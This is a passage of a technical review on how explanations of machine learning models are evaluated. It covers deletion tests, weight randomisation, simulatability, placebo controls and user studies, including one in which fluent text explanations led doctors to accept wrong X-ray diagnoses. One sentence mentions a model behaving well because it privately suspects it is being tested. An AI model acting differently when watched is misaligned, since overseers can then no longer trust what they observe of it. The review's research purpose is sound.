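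*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for models that are weighted sums. Integrated gradients, occlusion and similar methods get the best possible deletion score when zero replaces the features, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get it when random noise disturbs them. The second result holds only if the noise lowers the features, as in the table. The noise in the printed proof has a positive average, which would raise the score for positive weights and reverse the order.

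The team then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 replacement values, including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement value that a researcher could choose a value to favour a particular method.

Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on this network, but because of a flaw in the test. It starts from an image made entirely of filler, and on average 80% of its score came from steps where the image was still unlike any in the network's training data, so the score depended mainly on how the network handles such images. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as other researchers had proposed, did not remove the dependence on the replacement value.

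Picard and colleagues found a trade-off among the existing replacement values. Those that removed the most information, judged by how far the network's outputs fell, also produced the strangest images. With some values, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of filler, so those values were not neutral.

Using an image generator to fill the gap realistically instead doesn't work for the husky classifier that relies on snow. If the map correctly marks the snow, the generator fills the gap with snow again to match the rest of the scene, so the score doesn't fall and the correct map looks wrong.

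To fix this, the team makes a separate filler image for each network. Software starts with an image that has the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs, then adjusts it until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The resulting image should contain no evidence, to the network, for any class. This filler removed information better than the existing values did while staying closer to familiar images. A better filler doesn't show that the test's ranking of methods is correct, however, and the software may fail to find the best one.

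### Scrambling the model's weights

Randomisation tests change the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

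Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values while working backward through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. So did its combination with Grad-CAM, the method used for the detailed map of the tiger cat in an earlier section. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

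The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the attributions. When they ignored the signs, the outline of a bird remained visible even after they scrambled many layers, but when they kept them, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of pictures could explain the failures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, so its map should look like the trained network's. They built a task in which each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on this task, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs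 for an untrained one.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further problems. First, they proved that meaningless noise gets close to the best possible score, because two noisy maps have nothing in common, so the test favours noisy methods. Second, scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling, and the test penalises that similarity.

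Randomisation and removal tests can give opposite results. In the same study, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients on the randomisation test, which scrambles the model, but clearly better on the removal test, which blurs the important regions of the image.

A method whose maps really are independent of the model is still not true to it. A randomisation test can flag such a method, especially on a task like the paired photographs, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

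### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. These spots appeared by chance, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

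*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem on a larger scale. Saliency maps of random networks can look sensible, and probes can recover information from such networks. Causal analyses, in which researchers change activations to find the components responsible for a behaviour, have also produced explanations of random networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence for sparse autoencoders. In many settings, features from random language models scored about as well as features from trained ones, both on reconstruction and on automated ratings of interpretability.

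Such explanations can be true, because even a random network computes something, and its gradient describes that computation correctly. But they don't show that the network has learned the concepts used in them.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a clinical trial. Researchers would first state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

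L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's true answer to q, answer that e implies)

where D measures the distance between the two answers. A question might be what the model would output if one forced a certain activation to zero. Researchers would report this error with its uncertainty, and test the explanation against alternatives, such as the hypothesis that a random network would have done as well.

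To test that hypothesis, one applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and counts how many fit at least as well as the original:

p = (1 + number of random copies that fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 copies fit as well as the original, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none fits as well.

The paper tried this on probes that detect whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did their results differ significantly from those on 100 randomised copies of the network. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the difference was significant only in the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the numbers that represent each word at the input, and random layers preserve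 it. A probe can therefore beat guessing without using anything the network learned, so the comparison with random copies is needed to show what training added.

Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. A deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Suppose two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation says that the signal passes through A, and another that it passes through B. Both give the right output for every input. Their predictions differ only when one intervenes on a unit, for example by forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

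Sparse autoencoders show how much explanations that fit the same model can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained them repeatedly on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them between runs. The paper on dead salmons proposes that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, instead of picking one arbitrarily.

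### Planting the answer

Simulation studies supply the missing answer by building it into the data. Dembinsky and colleagues' largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a known answer, either planted in artificial data or marked by people. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses data with 20 features, of which five determine the class and 15 are noise. In its simplest version, the class depends on weighted sums, so the researchers can calculate each feature's true share and compare it with the attributions. The simulations of disentangled attribution curves made a similar comparison between curves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) hides circles, squares and triangles in crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't help to predict the shape, so any colour that a map puts there counts as an error.

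Planting a rule in the data does not guarantee that the network learns that rule. A network could tell squares from circles by one corner alone, and a faithful map that marked only that corner would lose points for missing the rest of the square. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that planted answers are trustworthy only for handcrafted models, whose builders set the weights to follow the rule. However, such models may be unlike the trained networks that people want explained.

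Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure the answer on the trained network instead. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with removable parts such as beaks and wings. The true importance of part j is the fall in the score when the part disappears:

g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

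When a part is removed, the program that draws the birds can fill the gap with exactly what was behind that part. The network is also trained on some images with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an unusual input. This avoids the problem of replacement values, but only for synthetic data. The answer remains valid even if the network is often wrong, because it describes what the network does.

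The framework still includes a choice about what "important" means. For birds, it removes a whole part. For tables of numbers, it lowers a feature by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the same as measuring the gradient. In the earlier saturation example, this small change would make the "true" importance 0, and integrated gradients would lose points for its equally correct answer of 1.

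### Why these tests cannot rank the forms

Researchers designed most of these tests for attributions. Of the 41 groups of tests that Dembinsky and colleagues identified, 25 suit attributions. Published work supported using only six groups on concept explanations and two on text, although the team thinks researchers could adapt many more. Their classification has no separate category for trees of feature groups or importance curves. The next table covers all five forms.

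| Test | Saliency map | Concept score | Hierarchy | Importance curve | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Applies | After conversion | After conversion | After conversion | After conversion |
| Comparison with randomised models | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies only to descriptions of activations |
| Planted rule | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | After conversion |
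| Reconstruction error | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies only to descriptions of activations |
| Agreement with a known curve | After conversion | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies | After conversion |

The deletion test requires a ranking of input features, which only the saliency map supplies directly. Reconstruction error, the measure used to train natural language autoencoders, requires a text from which a second model can rebuild an activation. Measuring agreement with a known curve requires an explanation that is also a curve, though plotting a feature's attribution from a saliency method against its value in many cases gives a rough one.

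Randomisation applies to the most forms of explanation, but a language model with scrambled weights writes nonsense, so its self-explanations would pass trivially. Each of the other forms needs its own measure of similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation, so results are not directly comparable across forms. For example, a correlation of 0.2 between two maps is not on the same scale as a difference of 0.2 between two concept scores.

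Planted rules look more promising, because one could give every form of explanation the same rule to recover. But the choice of rule favours some forms over others. A rule that adds up separate effects has no interactions for a tree to reveal, and a list of single-word scores cannot express a rule that depends on a phrase like "not very good". Text explanations also need a judge to decide whether a sentence such as "the model mostly relies on age" states the rule.

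### What conversion loses

Turning every explanation into a ranking of features would make it possible to run the deletion test on them all. A saliency map loses nothing in this conversion, but the other forms lose what makes them different.

The tree for "not very good" shows how the score changes if "not" is removed. To run the deletion test, one has to flatten the tree into a ranking of words, such as "not, good, very". A word-by-word heat map with the same ranking would get the same result.

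Deletion uses only one point of an importance curve. In the pneumonia model, one could rank age by the height of its curve at the patient's own age. Deletion would then give the same result for any two curves with the same height at that age, even if one misdescribed the model at every other age.

To test a concept, one has to remove it from the input or from the activations. ConEx blanks out a region of the image, but this removes a golf ball's round shape along with its dimples, so one can't tell which of them mattered.

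Text explanations lose the most information when converted. The bank model's account of the refused loan becomes the ranking "job changes, guarantor, loan size", which leaves out the condition about the guarantor and the exception for large loans. A person or another model also has to do the conversion, so a bad result could come from either the explanation or the conversion.

When a template turns attribution scores into sentences, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend testing the underlying scores rather than the text, because the sentences only restate the scores.

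A fairer comparison would leave each explanation in its own form and test how well it helps a reader do a task that all the forms can help with. One candidate is predicting the model's output. How well a reader can do this is called simulatability.

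## How can unlike forms be scored on one scale?

A heat map and a paragraph have no common unit of measurement, but they can be compared by scoring how well their readers answer the same questions about the model. One group of readers gets the heat map and another gets the paragraph.

### What to ask the reader

Readers are most often asked to predict what the model will output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this ability, called simulatability, in two ways. In forward simulation, the reader studies explained examples and then predicts the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

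Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed such tests in 2017, but in their counterfactual version the reader edits the input herself to change the output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses that version.

A good explanation should also apply beyond the case it was written for. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, wrote related questions for each explanation, kept those for which the explanation implied an answer, and calculated two numbers:

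precision = share of these questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between these questions

"All birds can fly" has higher generality than "eagles have strong wings", because it implies answers to more varied questions. The first explanation has low precision if the model then outputs that penguins can't fly.

Precision had almost no correlation with how convincing people found an explanation (about 0.02), while different people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of about 0.38. In one case, GPT-4's answer was that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries seldom eat pork, but its later answer was that pork belly was not hard to find there.

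Another approach is to measure how much explanations help a student learn. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained a student model to imitate a teacher, with explanations available during training but not in the final test. The teaching value is

A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

where A is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree. In one experiment, the teachers were people who had highlighted the most telling passages in film reviews. A student trained on 600 highlighted reviews reached 81.5%, about the same as one trained on 1,200 plain reviews (81.1%).

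The most direct test of an explanation is whether it helps users do their jobs better, such as deciding when to trust a diagnosis. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains an algorithm to stand in for the user on a specific task, such as finding errors in a dataset, and compares its results with people's. Real tasks are closest to what users care about, but performance also depends on what users already know, which makes the explanation's contribution harder to measure.

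### Uplift

All of these tests produce a score for the reader. The explanation's contribution to that score is the uplift:

uplift = reader's score with the explanation − reader's score without it

A high score may be weak evidence of an explanation's quality unless we subtract the score readers would get without it. Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% for yes-or-no questions, but they did not measure how often readers would have been right without the explanations.

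Uplift also depends on how much the reader already knows. In another of Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, explanations improved a student's score on a question-answering task by 7.9 points when the student had 250 training examples, but the benefit disappeared by 16,000 examples. A fair comparison therefore requires all readers to start with the same information.

### Two models with the same heat map

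A small example shows how uplift can compare all five forms. Models A and B each take two features, x₁ and x₂, which are either present (1) or absent (0). Model A outputs 1 when exactly one feature is present. Model B outputs 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. All four inputs are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

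Suppose a reader knows these definitions but not which of the two models she is looking at. She sees that the output at (1, 0) is 1 and must predict the output if x₂ becomes 1. The right answer is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Without an explanation she can only guess, so she is right half the time.

A saliency map based on Shapley values doesn't help her, because it shows 0.25 for each feature in both models. Both models output 0.5 on average. In A, learning that x₁ = 1 leaves the average at 0.5, and then learning that x₂ = 0 raises it to 1. The same happens in the opposite order, so each feature adds 0 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, which averages to 0.25. In B, each feature adds 0.25 in either order.

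A hierarchy also gives scores to the features alone and to the pair, which reveals the interaction. If v is the average output when the reader knows only the listed features, the interaction is

v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₁) − v(x₂) + v(neither)

This is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 for A, and 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0 for B.

The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat at 0.5 for A, because A's outputs average 0.5 at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. For B, the curve rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

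For a concept score, suppose each model contains an activation that equals 1 when exactly one feature is present. A's output is this activation, while B's output does not depend on it. Raising it always raises A's output and never changes B's, so the TCAV score is 1 for A and 0 for B. But the user has to think of this concept first. If she tested "x₁ is present" on A instead, the score would be an uninformative 0.5, because x₁ raises the output when x₂ is absent and lowers it when x₂ is present.

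The sentence "the output is 1 only when exactly one feature is present" correctly describes model A, and "x₁ adds 0.5 and x₂ subtracts 0.5, regardless of each other" correctly describes model B. Swapping the two sentences gives each model a fluent but false explanation.

| What the reader gets | For model A | For model B | Right answers | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 50% | – |
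| Saliency map | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| Concept score, "exactly one present" | 1 | 0 | 100% | +50 |
| Hierarchy | Interaction of 0.5 | Interaction of 0 | 100% | +50 |
| Importance curve for x₁ | Flat at 0.5 | Rises from 0.25 to 0.75 | 100% | +50 |
| Correct sentence | "exactly one" | "regardless of each other" | 100% | +50 |
| Fluent false sentence | "regardless of each other" | "exactly one" | 0% | −50 |

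The false sentence is worse than no explanation. It agrees with the one output the reader has seen, so she has no reason to doubt it. Text has both the best and the worst uplift in the table, so testing a single source of text can't show how good text is as a form of explanation.

The saliency map fails here even though its numbers are correct, much as in the more general impossibility theorems described earlier. The other correct explanations tie because the question is easy for a reader who knows both definitions, so ranking them would take harder questions.

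### Winning on one question and losing on another

Real users don't have a list of possible models. Suppose a reader who knows nothing else about A has to say whether it uses x₁ at all. She would correctly answer yes from the saliency map, because the attribution is not zero. She would probably answer no from the flat curve, so the map is now the better explanation.

The test in which the reader edits the input gives yet another result, an uplift of zero for every form. Starting from (1, 0), changing either feature changes the output of both models, so every reader would succeed with or without an explanation.

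The same thing happens in experiments. Hase and Bansal's explanations based on typical examples helped people with counterfactual simulation but not with forward simulation. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether forecasts of a household's electricity use were reliable. For normal data, adding a written explanation raised the share of correct judgements from 95.0% to 98.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. For corrupted data, which made the forecasts unreliable, explanations lowered it from 30% to 15%. They described the misleading forecasts as if they made sense.

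Ranking forms on a single scale requires deciding how much each kind of question matters. Suppose readers using one form score 90% on predicting a model's outputs and 50% on spotting its errors, while readers using another score 70% and 80%. With equal weights, the second form scores higher, 75% to 70%. If four fifths of a user's questions are about predicting outputs and the rest are about spotting errors, the first scores higher, 82% to 72%.

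### What a fair comparison needs

The first requirement is a control group that sees no explanations. Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations, and attributed any improvement to the explanations. But in the forward test people also studied the examples a second time, which may have helped by itself. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much.

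Readers can also score well without learning anything about the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models that knew only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time, so they repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

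The explanations then changed few predictions. One method described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth", and another with words such as "professor", but the reader scored 71.2% with both. The differences were clearest on a harder task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks and including many of the model's errors.

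The second requirement is a placebo, an explanation that looks real but contains no information about the case. In a psychology experiment from the 1970s, people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a meaningless one. Most of the studies reviewed in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) compared giving an explanation with giving none, but the survey also describes a proposal to use placebos instead. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a later survey, recommends including both a placebo and a no-explanation condition when comparing several kinds of explanation.

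Lukassen and colleagues made placebos by attaching explanations to the wrong week's forecast. The readers, again language models, estimated how large each forecast's error was. They were right 45.0% of the time without text, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with the placebo. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. The text seems to have raised confidence more than accuracy, although 60 weeks of forecasts are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. All the readers also had the attributions the text was based on, so the test measured what the prose added to the attributions.

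Satisfaction ratings may not distinguish useful explanations from placebos. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about equally satisfied with both kinds, but did better on puzzles with the useful ones.

Tests with student models also need a placebo comparison. In one experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, a student model agreed with its teacher on 71.1% of film reviews without highlights, 75.8% with randomly chosen highlights and 77.1% with highlights from LIME. LIME's apparent gain of six points over no explanation falls to 1.3 points when the comparison is with random highlights.

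Another useful control for explanations of language models is text from a model other than the one being predicted. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested three open models that answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini, acting as the reader, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Giving the reader Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning increased exact matches for Llama 3 by 24.0 points. When the reader used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average.

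Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage or the task. The published prompts gave the reader both questions but not the passage, so any explanation that quoted or summarised the passage could help. Even a random sentence from it added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest.

A comparison also has to account for length and reading time. In the same study, Llama's reasoning averaged 31 words, about the same as a language model's rewording of the attributions, but the rewording added only 1.7 points, so length alone can't explain the difference in gains. Pruthi and colleagues controlled the amount of information by having each method highlight 10% of the words.

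Explanations of equal length can take different amounts of effort, since a tree with 30 nodes may take much longer to read than a 30-word sentence. Hase and Bansal gave each group the same number of examples but let people read at their own pace. A test for busy doctors should probably set a time limit instead.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's output simply by containing that output. LIME's explanations, for example, include an estimate of it. Hase and Bansal therefore never tested readers on inputs whose explanations they had seen.

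When a test does use the explained input, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for explanations that give away the output. It groups explanations by whether a simulator, a model standing in for the reader, can work out the output from the explanation alone. It then calculates the uplift for each group and averages the two results. For example, if 90 of 100 explanations give away the output and have an uplift of 40 points, while the other ten have none, the ordinary average is 36 points but the adjusted one is 20. An explanation can give away the output and still be good, since people's own explanations did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

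Withholding explanations during the final test is a stronger protection. Pruthi and colleagues created highlights that worked as a code, marking the first 10% of the words if the teacher classified a review as positive and the next 10% if negative. A reader who saw these highlights during the test could get every answer right without understanding anything. The code didn't help a student that was tested without it. One student trained on 1,000 reviews with the coded highlights agreed with its teacher 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% when trained without highlights.

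Hiding the names of the classes is less reliable. Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0" so that readers could not do the classification themselves. They then tested a fake method whose only concept for each class was that class's real name. This gave readers no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every genuine concept method because readers could match the labels to the names and then do the classification themselves.

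### Is prediction the same as understanding?

A reader can predict an output without understanding it. In the two-model example, the note "A outputs 0 at (1, 1)" would get a full score, although it gives no reason and covers only that input. The remedy is to test several changes that the explanation's writer did not know about. The sentence about "exactly one" feature gives the right answer for all four inputs. This difference in coverage is why Chen and colleagues measure generality as well as precision.

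An explanation can predict every output correctly without describing the model's internal workings. In the earlier example of two units that copy the same input, both explanations predicted every output correctly but gave different predictions for what would happen if someone forced one unit to a different value. An engineer who wants to repair a model needs an explanation that also predicts the results of such interventions. One can measure uplift on those predictions in the same way, but few readers other than engineers would need to make them.

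### Why not just run the model?

Anyone with access to a model can change the input and see what happens, which is more reliable than predicting the result from an explanation. But a person who has been refused a loan usually can't run the model, and people who can run it still have to choose which changes to try. A model with just 20 yes-or-no features has over a million possible inputs. If the intended users can run the model, the group without explanations should be able to run it too, so that the uplift measures what the explanation adds.

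*Would this change your answer?* accepts that predicting such changes is not useful in itself. It defends the task as practice for questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. If a method fails on questions whose answers researchers can check, they have less reason to trust it on questions whose answers they can't. This argument works only if the two kinds of question are similar enough, which is hard to establish.

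### Whose score counts?

The same explanation can help one reader and mislead another. Model A's curves for x₁ and x₂ are both flat at 0.5, so a beginner told that the output at (1, 0) is 1 might predict that it stays at 1 when x₂ changes to 1. An expert who knows how the curves are made would reason that 0.5 is the average of the outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the output at (1, 1) must be 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.

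This is a problem only if you want a single score that holds for everyone. Murdoch and colleagues' standard of relevancy depends on the audience, and a hospital needs to know what helps its own doctors. Researchers should therefore test several kinds of reader and report the results separately. Pruthi and colleagues ranked attribution methods using different student models and ways of training them, and the rankings agreed moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, explanations slightly helped three of the four language models, but not Llama-3.1-8B.

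Machine readers are cheap enough to run such comparisons at large scale, but they can use explanations that no person could. For example, a list of all the model's weights would let a computer predict every output perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only forms of explanation that people can read.

Whether a language model can stand in for a person depends on the model and the task. Chen and colleagues compared readers' predictions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50), while GPT-3.5 did worse (0.34). When the task was to predict which of two replies a model would prefer, people agreed with one another only weakly (0.27), so GPT-4's similar figure of 0.30 is weak evidence that it can replace them.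 *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both people and language models, which is safer.

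## Which forms have helped people in experiments?

Researchers can measure whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them trust the model more, and whether it makes them better at predicting the model's outputs, spotting its errors or making decisions with its help. A form of explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Most of the best-known comparisons between forms date from before 2025 and used models that are now old.

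### Working out what a model relies on

In one of the earliest of these experiments, people tried to work out whether a network relied on a picture or on the caption written across it. Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people online and gave each six tasks about one of the networks trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In each task, a person looked at four photographs with saliency maps from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

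People shown heat maps identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of heat map led people to the correct conclusion, the other kind did not, so an experiment with only one kind could have made heat maps look much better or worse.

TCAV scores matched what these networks relied on, but no participant saw the scores. The result therefore shows that two kinds of heat map failed on this question, but not that people would have done better with concept scores.

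In Achtibat and colleagues' later test with the black border, people did better with concepts than with plain heat maps. But the concepts came with their own heat maps and example images, so the test compared a plain map with a mixture of forms. The user studies of ConEx and FaCT measured whether people could recognise the concepts or thought they saw a meaning in them, which is an easier test.

### Predicting what a model will do

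*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether heat maps help people predict a model's outputs. The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse for each of 14 new photographs, and earned a 50-pence bonus for each correct prediction.

Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs. The network had recognised the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 photographs. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, so the explanation couldn't reveal the answer.

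Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores changed how confident people were.

People had most trouble with the network's mistakes. Across all the groups, they were right 79.4% of the time when the network had correctly recognised the animal, 46.9% when it had reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it had missed one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen the photographs so that it was right in only 42.9%. People fairly clearly overestimated the network's accuracy, but the order and mix of the photographs don't allow a firm comparison between kinds of error.

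The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network responded to. Among those with maps, 83.9% of the features listed were ones a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as its ears, legs or outline, compared with 54.6% among those without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours.

Noticing a horse's legs doesn't tell a person how far the score would fall if the legs were hidden, which they need to know to predict the output for a new photograph. A map also can't show a general property such as poor contrast, because contrast has no location. When the network failed to recognize an animal, the map was usually almost blank and gave people little idea of what was missing. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest adding a global measure, such as a concept score, to show how much a feature usually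 matters.

*Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022) describes four user studies and similarly concludes that saliency maps improve people's predictions, but "only moderately". Hase and Bansal's experiments showed that an explanation can help with one kind of prediction but not another.

### Choosing the better of two models

A developer may have two models that disagree and want to know which will work better on new data. Singh and colleagues tested whether trees of feature groups help with this choice. They recruited 11 graduate students who had taken a machine learning class, and compared the trees with three methods that score words or image patches separately: integrated gradients, occlusion and contextual decomposition without a tree.

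The worse model in each pair was a copy of the better one with some of its weights scrambled. On ImageNet photographs, this lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%. For each choice, students saw explanations from both models for two examples. One model was right on the first example and the other on the second, so students couldn't choose by counting correct answers. Each student made 36 choices, covering photographs, film reviews and handwritten digits.

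On ImageNet, students did better than chance only with the trees, but the gaps between the trees and the other methods had p-values between 0.07 and 0.15, so they could be due to luck. On film reviews, students did better than chance with either the trees or plain contextual decomposition, and the two did not differ significantly. Both methods use the same scores, so the scores may have helped more than the tree did. On handwritten digits, the trees did about as well as the other methods.

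The students also ranked the explanations by how much each made them trust a model's prediction. Trees came first by a significant margin on photographs and film reviews, with an average of 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet. But all the predictions in this part were correct and came from the better model, so the test couldn't show whether a tree would also make people trust a wrong prediction.

More trust is only good if the model is reliable. Alqaraawi and colleagues recount that in the original experiment with the husky classifier, people trusted the model less after they saw the explanations. That was a success because the classifier was really detecting snow.

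### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

A doctor can usually see a model's diagnosis on her screen, so she needs to decide whether to accept it rather than predict it. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students on this task, comparing text explanations with heat maps. Most participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

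Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. For every X-ray, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. One block had no explanations, one had Grad-CAM maps, one had text and one had both. The same classifier made all the suggestions, although participants believed that each block used a different model. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time.

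The text came from a generator trained on sentences from radiology reports. The generator received the predicted finding along with the image, so its text supported that finding even when the finding was wrong. Three radiologists rated, from 1 to 7, how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness is different from faithfulness, because an explanation could accurately describe a real shadow on the lung even if the diagnosis was wrong or the classifier had ignored the shadow.

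After all four blocks, participants ranked them from 1 (best) to 4:

| Explanation | Average rank | Ranked first by | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 seconds |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 seconds |
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 seconds |
| Both | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 seconds |

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four blocks. Differences appeared when the researchers analyzed cases with right advice separately from cases with wrong advice.

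When the advice was wrong, participants were less accurate with text alone than with the map (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). In the most dangerous cases, where wrong advice came with an explanation that the radiologists had rated relatively highly, participants with text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the model than participants with no explanation.

When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, the same readiness to agree made participants 6.6 points more accurate with text than with maps. Overall, they agreed with the model 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other blocks. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust text because it sounds assertive or human. Readiness to agree causes fewer errors when the model is right more often, so the result might be different for a model with 95% accuracy.

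Participants given both text and a map were the most accurate group when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In these cases, they were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation, 7.1 points more than those with text alone and 4.5 points more than those with maps alone. When right advice came with a poor explanation or wrong advice came with a good one, maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination by 3.9, though the 3.9-point drop could be due to chance.

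The researchers call the combination the most useful type of explanation, but over all the cases it gave no significant advantage and took seven seconds longer per X-ray than no explanation. A doctor can't know which kind of case she has, so a hospital would benefit from the combination only if the explanations reliably got worse when the model was wrong. A generator that argues for whatever the model predicts is unlikely to do this, and a more fluent one might hide the errors better.

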